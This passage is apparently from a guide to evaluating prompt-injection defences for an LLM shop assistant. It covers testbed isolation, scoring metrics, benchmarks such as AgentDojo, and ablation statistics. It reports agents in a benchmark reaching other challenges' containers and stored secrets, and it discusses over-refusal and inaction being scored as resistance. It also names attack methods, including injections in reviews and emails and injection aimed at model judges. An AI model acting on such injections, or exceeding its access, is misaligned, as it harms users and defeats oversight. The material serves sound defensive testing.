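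Before a reset, she can plant a harmless file on the server, a distinctive sentence in a review, another in a chat, and a made-up order. After the reset, she looks for all four, including in the search index, and should find none. This test reveals any part of the system that the reset missed, but it doesn't detect malicious software.

### Starting, resetting and retiring the testbed

The builder should finish the isolation before she turns on any weakness.

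1. Create the machines from the saved copy, with every mode's defences on. Write down who owns the testbed and the date when it will shut itself down.
2. Load the fake data and credentials, close the network and connect the relay.
3. Run the tests for public exposure, credentials, cloud roles and outbound connections. Then send one ordinary request to check that the assistant still works.
4. Save the test results with the network settings and the version of the saved copy.
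5. Switch on the vulnerable mode and admit the students.

If someone later discovers a fault, the record in step 4 lets the evaluator identify which runs used the faulty configuration. SC Media recommends that every evaluation leave such a record.

Between classes or test runs, the builder copies out the logs, destroys the machines, creates new ones and searches for the planted markers. She also repeats the outbound test, because a rebuild can restore a default network setting. The saved logs still contain the attackers' text, so if she asks an AI assistant to summarise them, an indirect injection may work on that assistant.

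It is easy to forget to take down a vulnerable deployment. Help Net Security reports that virtual machines set up for short demonstrations were still reachable months later, with working permissions. An automatic shutdown date helps, but someone can restart a stopped machine, so the builder should delete the machines, their disks and backups, the public address and any cloud role. She should then cancel the relay's key and, the next day, check that neither the old address nor the old key works.

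### Why the hardened mode needs the same isolation

Putting the hardened mode on a public website, even as a demonstration, is risky because an intruder may be able to switch its defences off. Pentera notes that anybody who logs in to DVWA as administrator can move it from "impossible" to "low" with one click. The defences may also cover only the weaknesses the builder knows about.

Isolating the two modes unequally would also spoil the comparison. If the vulnerable shop assistant could reach the invented attacker's server while a firewall blocked the hardened one from sending anything out, data leaks would stop in the hardened mode even if its filter and system prompt did nothing. A builder who wants to measure what a firewall contributes can make it switchable like any other defence, inside a fixed barrier around both modes.

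## Scoring attacks and ordinary work

To compare the shop assistant's two modes, the builder has to decide after every run whether the attack worked and whether the assistant did its job. Before the first run, she should write down the attacker's goal in terms that a program can check, such as "The payment service refunds an order that belongs to another customer." If the goal were only "The assistant misbehaves," people could disagree about whether an attack had worked.

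### Five kinds of evidence

Training labs often use a flag, a secret string that a learner finds by completing the attack and submits for credit. The AI Security Consortium generates AIGoat's flags with HMAC, a cryptographic function, and a different secret for each user, so students can't guess or share them. A lab records a false success when somebody finds the flag by another route. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that agents in ProjectDiscovery's internal benchmarks accessed other challenges' containers, public source code and stored secrets. A lab misses a success when the attack does harm without revealing the flag, for example if a student obtains another customer's address but never opens the record that holds the flag.

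A canary is a unique fake secret planted so that its appearance in an output proves a leak. The shop's builder might put an invented discount code in the system prompt and have a program search every reply for it. The search misses a leak if the model spells the code backwards or splits it between two messages. The assistant may also reveal the code to ordinary customers, in which case finding it after an attack doesn't prove that the attack worked. Agents can expose sensitive information while handling harmless requests, so Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested them on 12 realistic tasks with no attacker.

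One way to score an attack is to check the database for a change that shows harm, such as a refund on the wrong order. This check records a false success if the refund is left over from an earlier run that the builder forgot to reset. It misses a real success if the assistant gives the attacker store credit instead and the shop records credit in a different table.

An unauthorised tool call appears in the log even when the payment service rejects it. Scoring attacks by tool calls gave many false successes in Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the benchmark's own code added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection. When they let the agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

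A strict check on tool calls can also miss successful attacks. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks in two ways. Under strict scoring, a transfer to the wrong account counted as a failed attack even though the agent had obeyed the injection. Relaxed scoring also counted harmful calls with wrong or missing details as successes, which raised the attack success rate for four of ten models by up to 5.4 percentage points.

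Finally, a person or a model can read the transcript and judge it. A judge may record a false success if the assistant writes "I have refunded your order" when no refund took place. It may miss a real success if the assistant pays the attacker and then ends with a polite answer about a product. A model judge may also follow an injection in the transcript. Still, for some attack goals there is nothing else to check. If a poisoned review makes the assistant describe a dangerous heater as safe, no record changes, so a person or a model has to read the answer.

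For the refund attack, the builder should log the tool calls to measure how often the model obeyed the attacker, and the payments to measure how often the shop lost money as a result.

### How AgentDojo checks a run

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection attacks on agents, relies on changes to simulated data for scoring. It has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A run in the workspace has five steps.

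1. The code creates an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive with invented contents.
2. It puts the attacker's text into a placeholder, such as the body of an email that the agent will need to read.
3. The agent receives the user's task, perhaps to summarise one day's appointments, and calls tools that read or change the data.
4. When the agent stops, a utility function takes its answer and the state of the environment before and after the run, and returns true or false for the user's task.
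5. A security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether the agent emailed the user's security code to an outsider.

Both functions are ordinary code, so they always return the same result for the same data, and injected text can't instruct them to return a different one. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected model judges for this reason.

The functions detect only what their programmer wrote them to detect. One attacker in the travel environment wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information. In the 2024 tests this attack had a success rate of 0%, even though the agent often did one of the two things. A run in which the agent only emailed the information to a stranger would count as a failed attack, despite the harm to the user. The shop's builder can avoid this problem by checking for each harm separately.

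A check also needs testing. AgentDojo stores a list of tool calls that completes each user task and each attacker goal, so a programmer can run the list and see whether the check returns true. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the attacker's goals to the agent as if they were the user's requests. If the agent can't do the job even then, a failed injection is little evidence that it is secure. *SkillLifeBench* (2026), a security benchmark for the add-on skills that agents use, tests its checks with both safe and harmful workflows. The shop's builder can do the same by hand with one proper refund and one forbidden one.

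### Where the checks go wrong

Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited AgentDojo and found two kinds of error that made agents look less useful under attack than they were. In some tasks, the injection replaced information the agent needed. In one, it overwrote the items and amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attacker couldn't pay the bill correctly. In a Slack task, the agent had to send somebody a summary, and the check required that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sent the correct summary and one other message failed. After repairs to the placeholders and checks, GPT-4o's task success under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

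An attack can also change what the correct answer is. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice to payee A. If a hostile note on the invoice says to pay B, and the agent does, the attack worked. But if the tester replaces A with B in the invoice's trusted payee field, paying B is correct.

Some researchers accept any altered test case whose text stays mathematically close to the original. When Shahriyar and colleagues applied such a rule to stored runs of the small model Mistral, they counted successful attacks on all 64 tasks. In 38 of those tasks, every success came from a test case that had changed the task, leaving 26 tasks with a valid success. The rule had also excluded 367 of the 640 valid attacks because the added notes changed the text too much. Restoring them raised the count from 26 to 48. Because the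 rule both admitted false successes and excluded real ones, neither 64 nor 26 was a good estimate of how many tasks an attacker could hijack.

### AgentDojo in 2026

Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *SecPO* (2026), an October paper on training models to resist injections, uses version 1.2.1. The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which made 629 pairs within its four environments. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 pairs in version 1.2.1. All the growth is in the workspace environment, which went from 240 pairs to 560. A new average over all pairs therefore gives the workspace more weight and isn't directly comparable with one from 2024.

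The fixed attacks no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues, who include two of AgentDojo's creators, tried seven attack templates on 130 pairs and counted a pair as broken if any template worked. Without an added defence, the share of broken pairs was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.8% for GPT-5.5, but 83.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Attacks that people and programs developed by trial and error had higher success rates on a set of banking tasks, at 14.3% against Opus 4.7 and 19% against GPT-5.5. A score near zero on the standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

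AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly easy. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, reports that they average three steps and argues that this is too few to represent real deployments. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend their corrected version, AgentDojo-Revised, but *SecPO*, *SecOPD* and Zhang and colleagues report results on version 1.2.1. AgentDojo is still a good model of how to write checks. Anyone quoting a score from it needs to give the version, the attack and the scoring rule.

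### Four rates and what to divide by

| Rate | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal | All valid attack attempts |
| Ordinary-task success | Legitimate tasks completed correctly | All legitimate tasks, with no attack present |
| Task success under attack | The user's tasks completed correctly | All valid attack attempts made during a user's task |
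| Wrongful refusal | Legitimate requests that the application refuses or blocks | All legitimate requests, with no attack present |

Task success under attack and attack success can overlap, because an agent may finish both the user's job and the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues define task success under attack as solving the task without adversarial side effects, but in AgentDojo runs by Shahriyar and colleagues, the user's check and the attacker's check both passed 186 times. A separate figure for how often the application completed the task and resisted the attack would be useful.

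The builder needs to define "valid" in the table carefully. In the same experiment, the model saw the injected text in only 1,089 of 2,592 attack runs (42%). In the rest, the agent never opened the poisoned email or file, so nobody can tell whether it would have ignored the injection or obeyed it. The builder could drop such runs, but in the hardened mode the text may be missing because a filter removed it, which should count as a successful defense. She should therefore choose the valid attempts without looking at the hardened results, for example by confirming that the vulnerable assistant retrieves the poisoned review, and use the same list for both modes.

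An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per task. In one of Shahriyar and colleagues' comparisons, attacks on the model Qwen2.5 succeeded in 206 of 450 runs, or 46%. But each task faced several attacks, and all 64 tasks had at least one success, so the rate per task was 100%. The per-task rate reflects what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly, rather than the result of a typical attempt from that set.

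When an incomplete log leaves it unclear whether an attempt worked, *SkillLifeBench* reports a range. With p successes and u unresolved runs among N, the true rate lies between p/N and (p + u)/N. If 12 of 100 attacks on the shop succeed and four are unresolved, the rate is between 12% and 16%. Counting the four as failures could make the defence look stronger than it is.

### The shop assistant's results

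Suppose the builder runs 100 attacks and 100 ordinary tasks in each mode. Each attack is an injection in a product review that the assistant reads while helping a customer. The last column shows an assistant that refuses every message. All the numbers are invented.

| Rate | Vulnerable mode | Hardened mode | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Ordinary-task success | 95% | 83% | 0% |
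| Task success under attack | 70% | 74% | 0% |
| Wrongful refusal | 1% | 13% | 100% |

The assistant that refuses everything scores best of the three on attack success alone, and only the other rows show that it is useless for ordinary work.

A defence can stop every attack in a test and also stop most ordinary work. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put an injection detector in front of GPT-4o on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks for agents, attack success fell from 56.09% to 0%, and ordinary-task success fell from 51.73% to 6.9%. A model with no defence can also get a perfect attack score by failing to act. Zhang and colleagues first recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo, but they found in the logs that the model often put off financial actions when it thought the request lacked detail. They added a prompt saying it had enough information to act, so that inaction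 would not be counted as resistance.

In the shop, hardening lowers attack success by 48 percentage points and ordinary-task success by 12. The refusal row shows that the hardened mode refuses 12 more legitimate requests than the vulnerable one. Each mode also fails four tasks for other reasons, so wrongful refusals account for the whole loss. The builder can read the 13 refused messages to find out which rule blocked them. If the loss had come from wrong answers, she would have looked at the markers around the documents or the longer system prompt instead.

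Whether a 12-point drop in completed ordinary requests is acceptable depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, then in every 10,000 messages hardening would prevent about five successful attacks and cause about 1,200 more ordinary requests to fail, or roughly 250 failures for each attack prevented. That is not worthwhile if a successful attack loses the shop one kettle, but perhaps it is if the attack exposes every customer's address.

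### Checking a scanner against both modes

A scanner is a program that looks for weaknesses in an application by attacking it or reading its code. The vulnerable mode contains weaknesses the scanner should find, and the hardened mode contains repaired versions it should not flag.

Sensitivity is the share of the known weaknesses that the scanner finds. The false-positive rate is the share of the repaired cases on which it raises an alarm. If a scanner finds 32 of 40 seeded weaknesses, its sensitivity is 32/40, or 0.8. If it raises alarms on 10 of 50 repaired cases, its false-positive rate is 10/50, or 0.2. Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden, is the first minus the second:

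J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

A perfect scanner has a J of 1. A scanner that raises an alarm on everything finds all 40 weaknesses, but its true and false positive rates are both 1, so its J is 0. A scanner that never raises an alarm also scores 0. J therefore doesn't reward treating every case the same way, which is what makes an assistant that refuses everything look good.

However, J doesn't show how many alarms will be worth reading. Suppose the same scanner examines 500 places in a real application, and five of them are weak. It will find about four of the five and raise about 99 false alarms on the other 495. J is still 0.6, but an engineer checking the alarms will probably give up before reaching the fourth real weakness.

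The ten alarms on the hardened mode need manual review, because "repaired" only means that the builder fixed the weakness she knew about. If three of the alarms are real weaknesses, she should remove those cases from the repaired set, which lowers the false-positive rate to 7/47, about 0.15, and raises J to about 0.65. She should repair the three and add them to the list for the next test, but leave the current sensitivity at 32/40. Counting only the extra weaknesses this scanner found would inflate its sensitivity, because there may be others it missed.

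Scoring also requires a rule for matching alarms to weaknesses, because a scanner can report the same flaw several times in different words. EthiBench, a benchmark from the security company Ethiack, compares agents' reports with 108 weaknesses documented by experts. According to PentesterLab, a language model decides which descriptions match, and each weakness earns credit only once. PentesterLab notes that the expert list may be incomplete and that the agent's report goes straight into that model's prompt. An agent could therefore put a prompt injection in its report.

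EthiBench cannot be used to calculate J because its targets are deliberately vulnerable and have no matching repaired cases. Praxen's scan of HelperBot also lacks a hardened counterpart for comparison. It produced 14 findings, one of which only notes that the target is a training fixture, but this total does not measure false alarms.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues do report both kinds of error for their Sanitizer, a model that removes injections from tool results before the agent reads them. It caught 99.53% of attacks with no false positives, which gives a J of about 0.995. But they also found two ordinary tasks that failed because the Sanitizer had deleted information the agent needed, so their count of false positives must leave out some wrongful deletions. And when they used stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, 30% succeeded, so an error rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for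 another.

### Checking a model judge

The two modes can test a model judge in the same way, as long as a database can confirm the outcomes of some attacks. In the shop example, the payment records show that 72 of the 200 attacks succeeded, 60 in the vulnerable mode and 12 in the hardened mode. The builder gives the judge all 200 transcripts without the outcomes or modes. If the judge marks 54 of the 72 successful attacks and 16 of the 128 failed attacks as successes, its sensitivity is 0.75, its false-positive rate is 0.125, and its J is 0.625.

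If those error rates are the same in both modes, they distort the comparison in a predictable way. Let t be the true attack success rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The judge reports

s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + J × t

The measured rate is 0.125 + 0.625 × 0.60, or 50%, for the vulnerable mode and 0.125 + 0.625 × 0.12, or 20%, for the hardened mode. The measured drop is therefore 30 points, which is the true drop of 48 points multiplied by J. The judge's errors make the defence look weaker than it is and the hardened mode look more dangerous.

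The judge's error rates may well differ between the modes. A judge that treats any refusal as proof of safety will miss more successful attacks in the hardened mode, where refusals are common, and will make the defence look stronger than it is. The builder should therefore calculate both rates separately for each mode. The hardened mode has only 12 real successes, so the estimate of the judge's sensitivity there will be very uncertain, and she may need to add transcripts of successful attacks.

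Some outcomes, such as the false claim about the heater, cannot be checked against a database. For these, two people can independently label a sample of transcripts and discuss any they disagree on. Their labels then replace the payment records. People can also be wrong, but an injection written for a language model is unlikely to work on them.

A total score can hide a critical security failure. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes a coding-agent test that allowed up to three failed checks. One run passed with two failures, one of which was the required security check. Under a rule such as "secure if at least nine of ten checks pass", the shop's assistant would pass even if its only failure was refunding a stranger's order.

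## Measuring what each defence contributes

In the invented results for the shop assistant, attack success fell from 60% in the vulnerable mode to 12% in the hardened mode. The hardened mode switches on three defences at once, so the 48-point drop is their combined effect. If the input filter annoys customers and the builder considers removing it, she can't tell from these totals how much protection she would lose.

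Some published results have the same gap. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) protected agents with four layers of defence. For one agent, attack success fell from 49.2% with no protection to 26.4% with all four layers on. The main results test the layers only together. Lin's team argues from the design that every layer is necessary, which may be right, but dividing the 22.8-point drop among the layers requires an ablation, which adds or removes one defence while keeping everything else fixed.

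### Two filters that overlap

Suppose 50 attacks succeed in the vulnerable mode. Filter A alone stops 30 of them, and filter B alone also stops 30. With both filters on, 35 attacks fail. So the two filters have 25 blocked attacks in common, each filter also stops five that the other misses, and 15 attacks get past both.

| How the builder measures the contribution | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
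| Add the filter to an application with no defences | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Remove the filter from an application with both | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average over both orders of adding them | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

A builder who switches on filter A and then filter B will report that A stops 30 attacks and B stops only five more. If she switches on B first, she will report that B stops 30 and A only five more, even though the filters and the attacks are the same.

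The average removes this effect of order. Each filter stops 30 attacks when it comes first and five more when it comes second, so its average is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5, and the two averages add up to the 35 attacks that the pair stops. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. With more than two defences, the builder lists every order of switching them on, counts the extra attacks each defence stops when she adds it, and averages over all the orders. Three defences have six orders, and she can calculate the averages by testing the eight on/off combinations. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same average to divide credit among attacks that developers use as training data, and compares it with the two simpler measures in the table.

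The Shapley value shares credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to which filters to keep. If the builder removes filter A from the pair, five more attacks will succeed, not 17.5. If she can use only one filter, it will stop 30 attacks.

Defences can also depend on each other. Suppose the shop puts markers around retrieved documents and adds a rule to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions between the markers. Each change might stop no attacks alone, but the two together might stop 20. Removing either one would then let all 20 through, so a test that removes one defence at a time would count 20 stopped attacks for each. The total would be 40, twice the real benefit.

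Research papers commonly measure a defence's contribution by removing it from the complete system. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's tool calls in several layers. Attack success rises to 38.95% for direct injections without the layer that checks whether a call suits the task, and to 13.33% for indirect injections without the layer that tracks untrusted data. These figures show how much protection the complete system would lose without each layer, but they exclude attacks that another layer also stops.

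"Off" also needs a definition. Suppose the shop's filter passes doubtful messages to a slower check that accepts or rejects them. If the builder turns off the slower check, the application could accept all of those messages or reject them all, and the check will seem to contribute a different amount in each case. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) measured this in a similar system and found that one stage's contribution ranged from 12 to 674 changed decisions, depending on the definition of "off". It recommends also replacing the stage with one that always gives the same answer. For 16 of the 19 layered defences it examined, the contributions of parts had been measured by removing or isolating them.

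### Four targets and 17 probes

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to match defences with the OWASP risks they stop. The targets were four small web servers that imitate an LLM application using fixed code instead of a model.

- **L0** has no defences. It repeats what it receives, reveals its system prompt if a request contains the word "verbatim", gives out canaries and lets anyone list its tools.
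- **L1** has a refusal filter, which compares each request with eight patterns from well-known attacks and returns a fixed refusal if one matches.
- **L2** has budget controls and no refusal filter. It limits the length of replies, allows only one model, and accepts at most five requests a second from one network address.
- **L3** has everything in L1 and L2. It also requires a login to see the tools and removes credentials and personal data from messages.

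A scanner sends 17 attack requests, called probes, covering five categories from OWASP's 2025 list. One probe can produce several findings because the scanner tries it at several addresses on the server.

Maiorano fixed the probes, their expected outcomes and three hypotheses before the first run. The first hypothesis was that the total number of findings would fall at every step from L0 to L3, and the second was that L3 would have none. The third was that the refusal filter and the budget controls would cover different risks, with L1 removing jailbreaks and prompt leaks but not unbounded consumption, and L2 removing unbounded consumption but not jailbreaks.

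The scanner then ran ten times against each target and produced these counts every time:

| Category (2025 number) | Probes | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks (LLM01) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
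| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The first two hypotheses held. The third held for L1, but L2 also stopped every jailbreak, prompt leak and disclosure of sensitive information, although it doesn't examine the meaning of requests. This happened because of its rate limit. The scanner sends all its probes from one address, and some probes send several requests in quick succession. Once these had used up the limit of five requests a second, L2 rejected whatever came next, including single jailbreak prompts. An attacker who waited a second between requests would probably have got through.

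Maiorano noticed this because the written predictions for L2 were wrong in those three categories. Without the predictions, the zeros could easily have been mistaken for a good result. Maiorano warns that a company might later relax its rate limit for heavy users and reopen a leak that nobody knew the limit was blocking. The paper's conclusion still credits budget controls with stopping sensitive information disclosure, which seems too generous because the effect was an accident of timing.

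Only L3 removed the excessive-agency findings. The probes in that category look for tools that anyone can list, so the new login is almost certainly responsible. But L3 also removes credentials and personal data, and no target has the login without this removal, or the reverse. The effect of removing personal data can't be measured, because L2's rate limit had already reduced the findings in that category to zero.

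The design also has no target that combines only the refusal filter and the budget controls. A full factorial design, which tests every combination of defences, would include this target and show whether the two strengthen or weaken each other. The number of combinations doubles with each new defence. Switching the refusal filter, budget controls, login and data removal on and off independently would require 16 targets, or 64 if the three budget controls were switched separately. For larger sets of defences, Maiorano suggests a fractional factorial design, which tests a planned selection of the combinations but cannot separate some joint effects.

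### Why ten runs gave the same answer

All ten runs produced the same count in every cell because almost nothing in the experiment could vary. The probes were fixed, and ordinary code returned the same reply to the same request. The scanner's only random choice was which expensive model to request from a list, and each target treated every name on that list the same way.

Maiorano calculated confidence intervals from the ten runs, and each interval was a single number. This shows that the software is repeatable, but not how much the results would vary with a real model or different attacks, so for those questions the ten runs provide no more information than one.

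In a second experiment, Maiorano collected 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. He told it to keep the attack's purpose and avoid its trigger words. L1 blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of their 100 paraphrases. For prompt leaks, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of 40 paraphrases. It blocked no originals or paraphrases in the other three categories.

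The low rate on the originals may matter more than the drop. The refusal filter removed every jailbreak finding in the first experiment, but blocked only a fifth of the jailbreaks in the larger set. The small set suited the filter unusually well because several of the filter's patterns, such as those for "developer mode" and a story about a grandmother, describe attacks that are also among the six jailbreak probes.

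Maiorano also concludes that budget controls withstand paraphrasing. When Maiorano sent the requests slowly enough to avoid the speed limit, L2 blocked 0% of both the originals and the paraphrases, so rewording could not have lowered its block rate. L2 and L3 had seemed to block at least 98% when the requests were sent quickly.

Another target put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind L3's defences, and its block rates were identical to L1's. Maiorano cautiously concludes that the model's own safety training made no measurable contribution beyond the filter's. Even that may be too strong, because the scoring counted an attack as blocked only if the server rejected the request or the reply contained the filter's phrase, "cannot help with that". If Gemini refused in other words, the attack would count as unblocked. A fairer test would remove the filter and have a person read a sample of the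 replies.

### Eight combinations of three defences

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran the full factorial design that Maiorano left out. PACE checks an agent's tool calls just before they run, and has three parts:

- **Path confinement (P)** traces where the material in a call came from, and blocks an unsafe call that untrusted or secret material could reach.
- **Capability and effect verification (C)** works out from the user's request what the agent may do, then checks the call's effects against that.
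- **Boundary adaptation (B)** adjusts what happens at the moment a call runs, and is meant to prevent needless refusals.

Three switches give eight combinations, or arms. Li's team ran the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks in every arm, using one model and one seed, for a total of 9,336 scored outcomes. Every arm, including the one with all defences off, used the same surrounding software, so the arms differ only in their switch settings. The switch for C turns on several components together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect.

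These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Measure | None | B | P | C | P+B | P+C | C+B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 37.4 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PASB, attack success | 41.4 | 41.4 | 31.0 | 0 | 39.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSB, attack success | 24.8 | 0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
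| AgentDojo, ordinary-task success | 76.8 | 76.8 | 13.6 | 64.6 | 13.6 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox, refusals | 42.2 | 0.8 | 78.4 | 99.3 | 46.5 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

On AgentDojo, removing any one part from the complete system leaves attack success at zero, even though P and C each stop every attack when added alone to an undefended agent. Testing only by removal would therefore suggest that none of the parts matters. Averaging each part's reduction over all six orders of adding them credits P and C with 18.0 points each and B with 1.4, which adds up to the full 37.4.

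But C is more useful than P. With P alone, the agent completes only 13.6% of ordinary tasks, against 64.6% with C alone. P stops attacks on AgentDojo largely by preventing the agent from doing its work. C also prevents every attack on PASB, whereas 31% succeed with P. This supports the claim by Li and colleagues that C provides most of the security. The last row shows B's main benefit. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions, an agent with C alone refuses 99.3% of the time, and adding B reduces this to 1.6%. Attack success is zero in both arms, so measuring it alone would miss this difference.

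C and B together did as well as the complete system on every attack measure in this table, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the full combination adds any security benefit. On the 60 cases from AgentDyn, success on ordinary tasks fell from 66.7% with no defence to 33.3% with all three parts, although PACE never lowered it by more than three points on the full benchmarks.

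Small differences between arms are weak evidence. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, adding B to C appeared to double the success rate of one kind of attack, from 8.3% to 16.7%. The test used only 24 WASP cases, split between two kinds of attack, so the increase was probably from one successful attack to two. Li's team does not claim that any component's effect is statistically significant.

### When the undefended agent already resists everything

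The row of zeros for Agent Security Bench can't show that any part of PACE improves security. No attack succeeded with the defences off, so a perfect defence would score the same as one that does nothing. The benchmark could still show that a defence makes security worse, if some attacks succeeded in a hardened arm. The same is true of InjecAgent-Enhanced, another set of injections in the comparison, where attack success was also zero in every arm.

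In this arm of the ablation, none of the 280 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 280 ordinary tasks. On the full Agent Security Bench, an undefended agent with the same model completed about 30% of ordinary tasks, and the five types of attack succeeded at rates from 13.25% to 88.5%. Li's team checked that they had selected the intended cases but could not explain the zero task scores. Perhaps the agent was hardly acting, in which case the failed attacks would not show that it was secure.

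*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found something similar on the same benchmark. Of 110 attacks that succeeded without a particular defence and failed with it, 76 ended without a tool call. The agent wrote out a plan at each step instead of acting, and the scoring counted this as a blocked attack.

The shop's builder should therefore run the vulnerable mode first and check that some attacks and most ordinary tasks succeed. If no attack works, she needs stronger attacks or a more typical baseline before she can compare defences.

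If a tester keeps only the attacks that worked in the first run, a defence can look more effective than it is. Suppose each of 100 attacks succeeds half the time with no defence. About 50 will work in the first run, and only about 25 of those will work again if she repeats them, still with no defence. If she repeats the 50 with a useless filter switched on, the filter will appear to have stopped 25 attacks. To avoid this, she can choose the attacks from one run and then make fresh runs in both modes for the comparison.

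### Comparing the same attack in two modes

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests defences for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. The benchmark has 313 cases and eight variants of the software, ordered roughly from no protection to full protection. This table shows how the main variants performed on 117 attacks that disguise a forbidden command and on 54 ordinary tasks.

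| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that checks command text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full set of checks | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, with a check that approved files haven't changed | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |
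| Structured requests only | 4 of 18 (22.2%) | 0 of 54 |

The gate applies fixed rules to the text of a command, so it always gives the same result for the same command. Attack success was 98.3% without it and 43.6% with it, and the gate denied no ordinary tasks. The sandbox, which limits where programs can write, lowered attack success much further but denied six ordinary tasks. Jing's simulation first counted 11 denials, but five were read-only operations it had misclassified as writes.

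Only attacks of the kind a defence is meant to stop can show what it contributes. The file check made no difference to the number of successful attacks here, which stayed at 36, because it protects against a different attack, in which somebody changes a file after the system has approved it. Against 31 attacks on the approval process, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3% with the check.

The last variant accepts only structured requests, which name an operation and a file in separate fields. Only 18 of the valid attacks come in that form. Its 22.2% rate doesn't show that it works better than the full set of checks, at 30.8%, because the two rates cover different attacks, and the other 99 might have been easier or harder to stop. With so few attacks, the rate is also very uncertain, and Jing gives a 95% interval of 9.0% to 45.2%. To compare the two variants, a tester would have to run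 the same 18 attacks against both.

When two variants face the same attacks, the tester can compare them attack by attack, as Jing did in a test with a real sandbox. Of 94 suitable payloads (attack commands), Jing excluded six that could still have reached the live system, after two payloads in an earlier trial without the sandbox had done so and deleted a protected file. Jing tested the other 88 with the sandbox on and with it off. Turning it off changed 45 payloads from refused to executed, and none from executed to refused.

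McNemar's exact test asks how surprising this would be if the sandbox made no difference. The 43 payloads with the same outcome in both modes favour neither side, so the test sets them aside. If the sandbox did nothing, each of the 45 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that all 45 go in one chosen direction is 0.5 multiplied by itself 45 times. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result in the opposite direction, which doubles the figure:

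p = 2 × 0.5⁴⁵ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this one-sided if the sandbox had no effect. If five outcomes change, all in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. With six, it is about 0.03. An ablation that changes fewer than six outcomes therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 in this test, even if it runs thousands of attacks.

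The size of the effect is 45 out of 88, or 51.1%, which the tiny p-value doesn't measure. The test also assumes that the 45 changes are independent, but Jing drew the payloads from a set with only 15 types of disguise. If payloads of the same type change together, there are fewer than 45 independent changes. Even ten independent changes in one direction would give a p-value of about 0.002, so the evidence that the sandbox has an effect is still strong.

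Pairing also reveals differences that don't appear in the totals. The 7.7% in the table comes from Jing's simulation of the sandbox, in which five payloads got through. When the payloads ran against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) had a harmful effect, but none of them was among the five that got through in the simulation.

### Repeating runs and giving a range

A single run of a live model can mislead even when the tester tries to remove randomness. Jing asked three hosted models to approve or refuse 150 actions, five times each, at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token. All five answers agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of the actions, depending on the model. Running each attack several times in each mode shows how much of the measured difference between modes could come from this variation.

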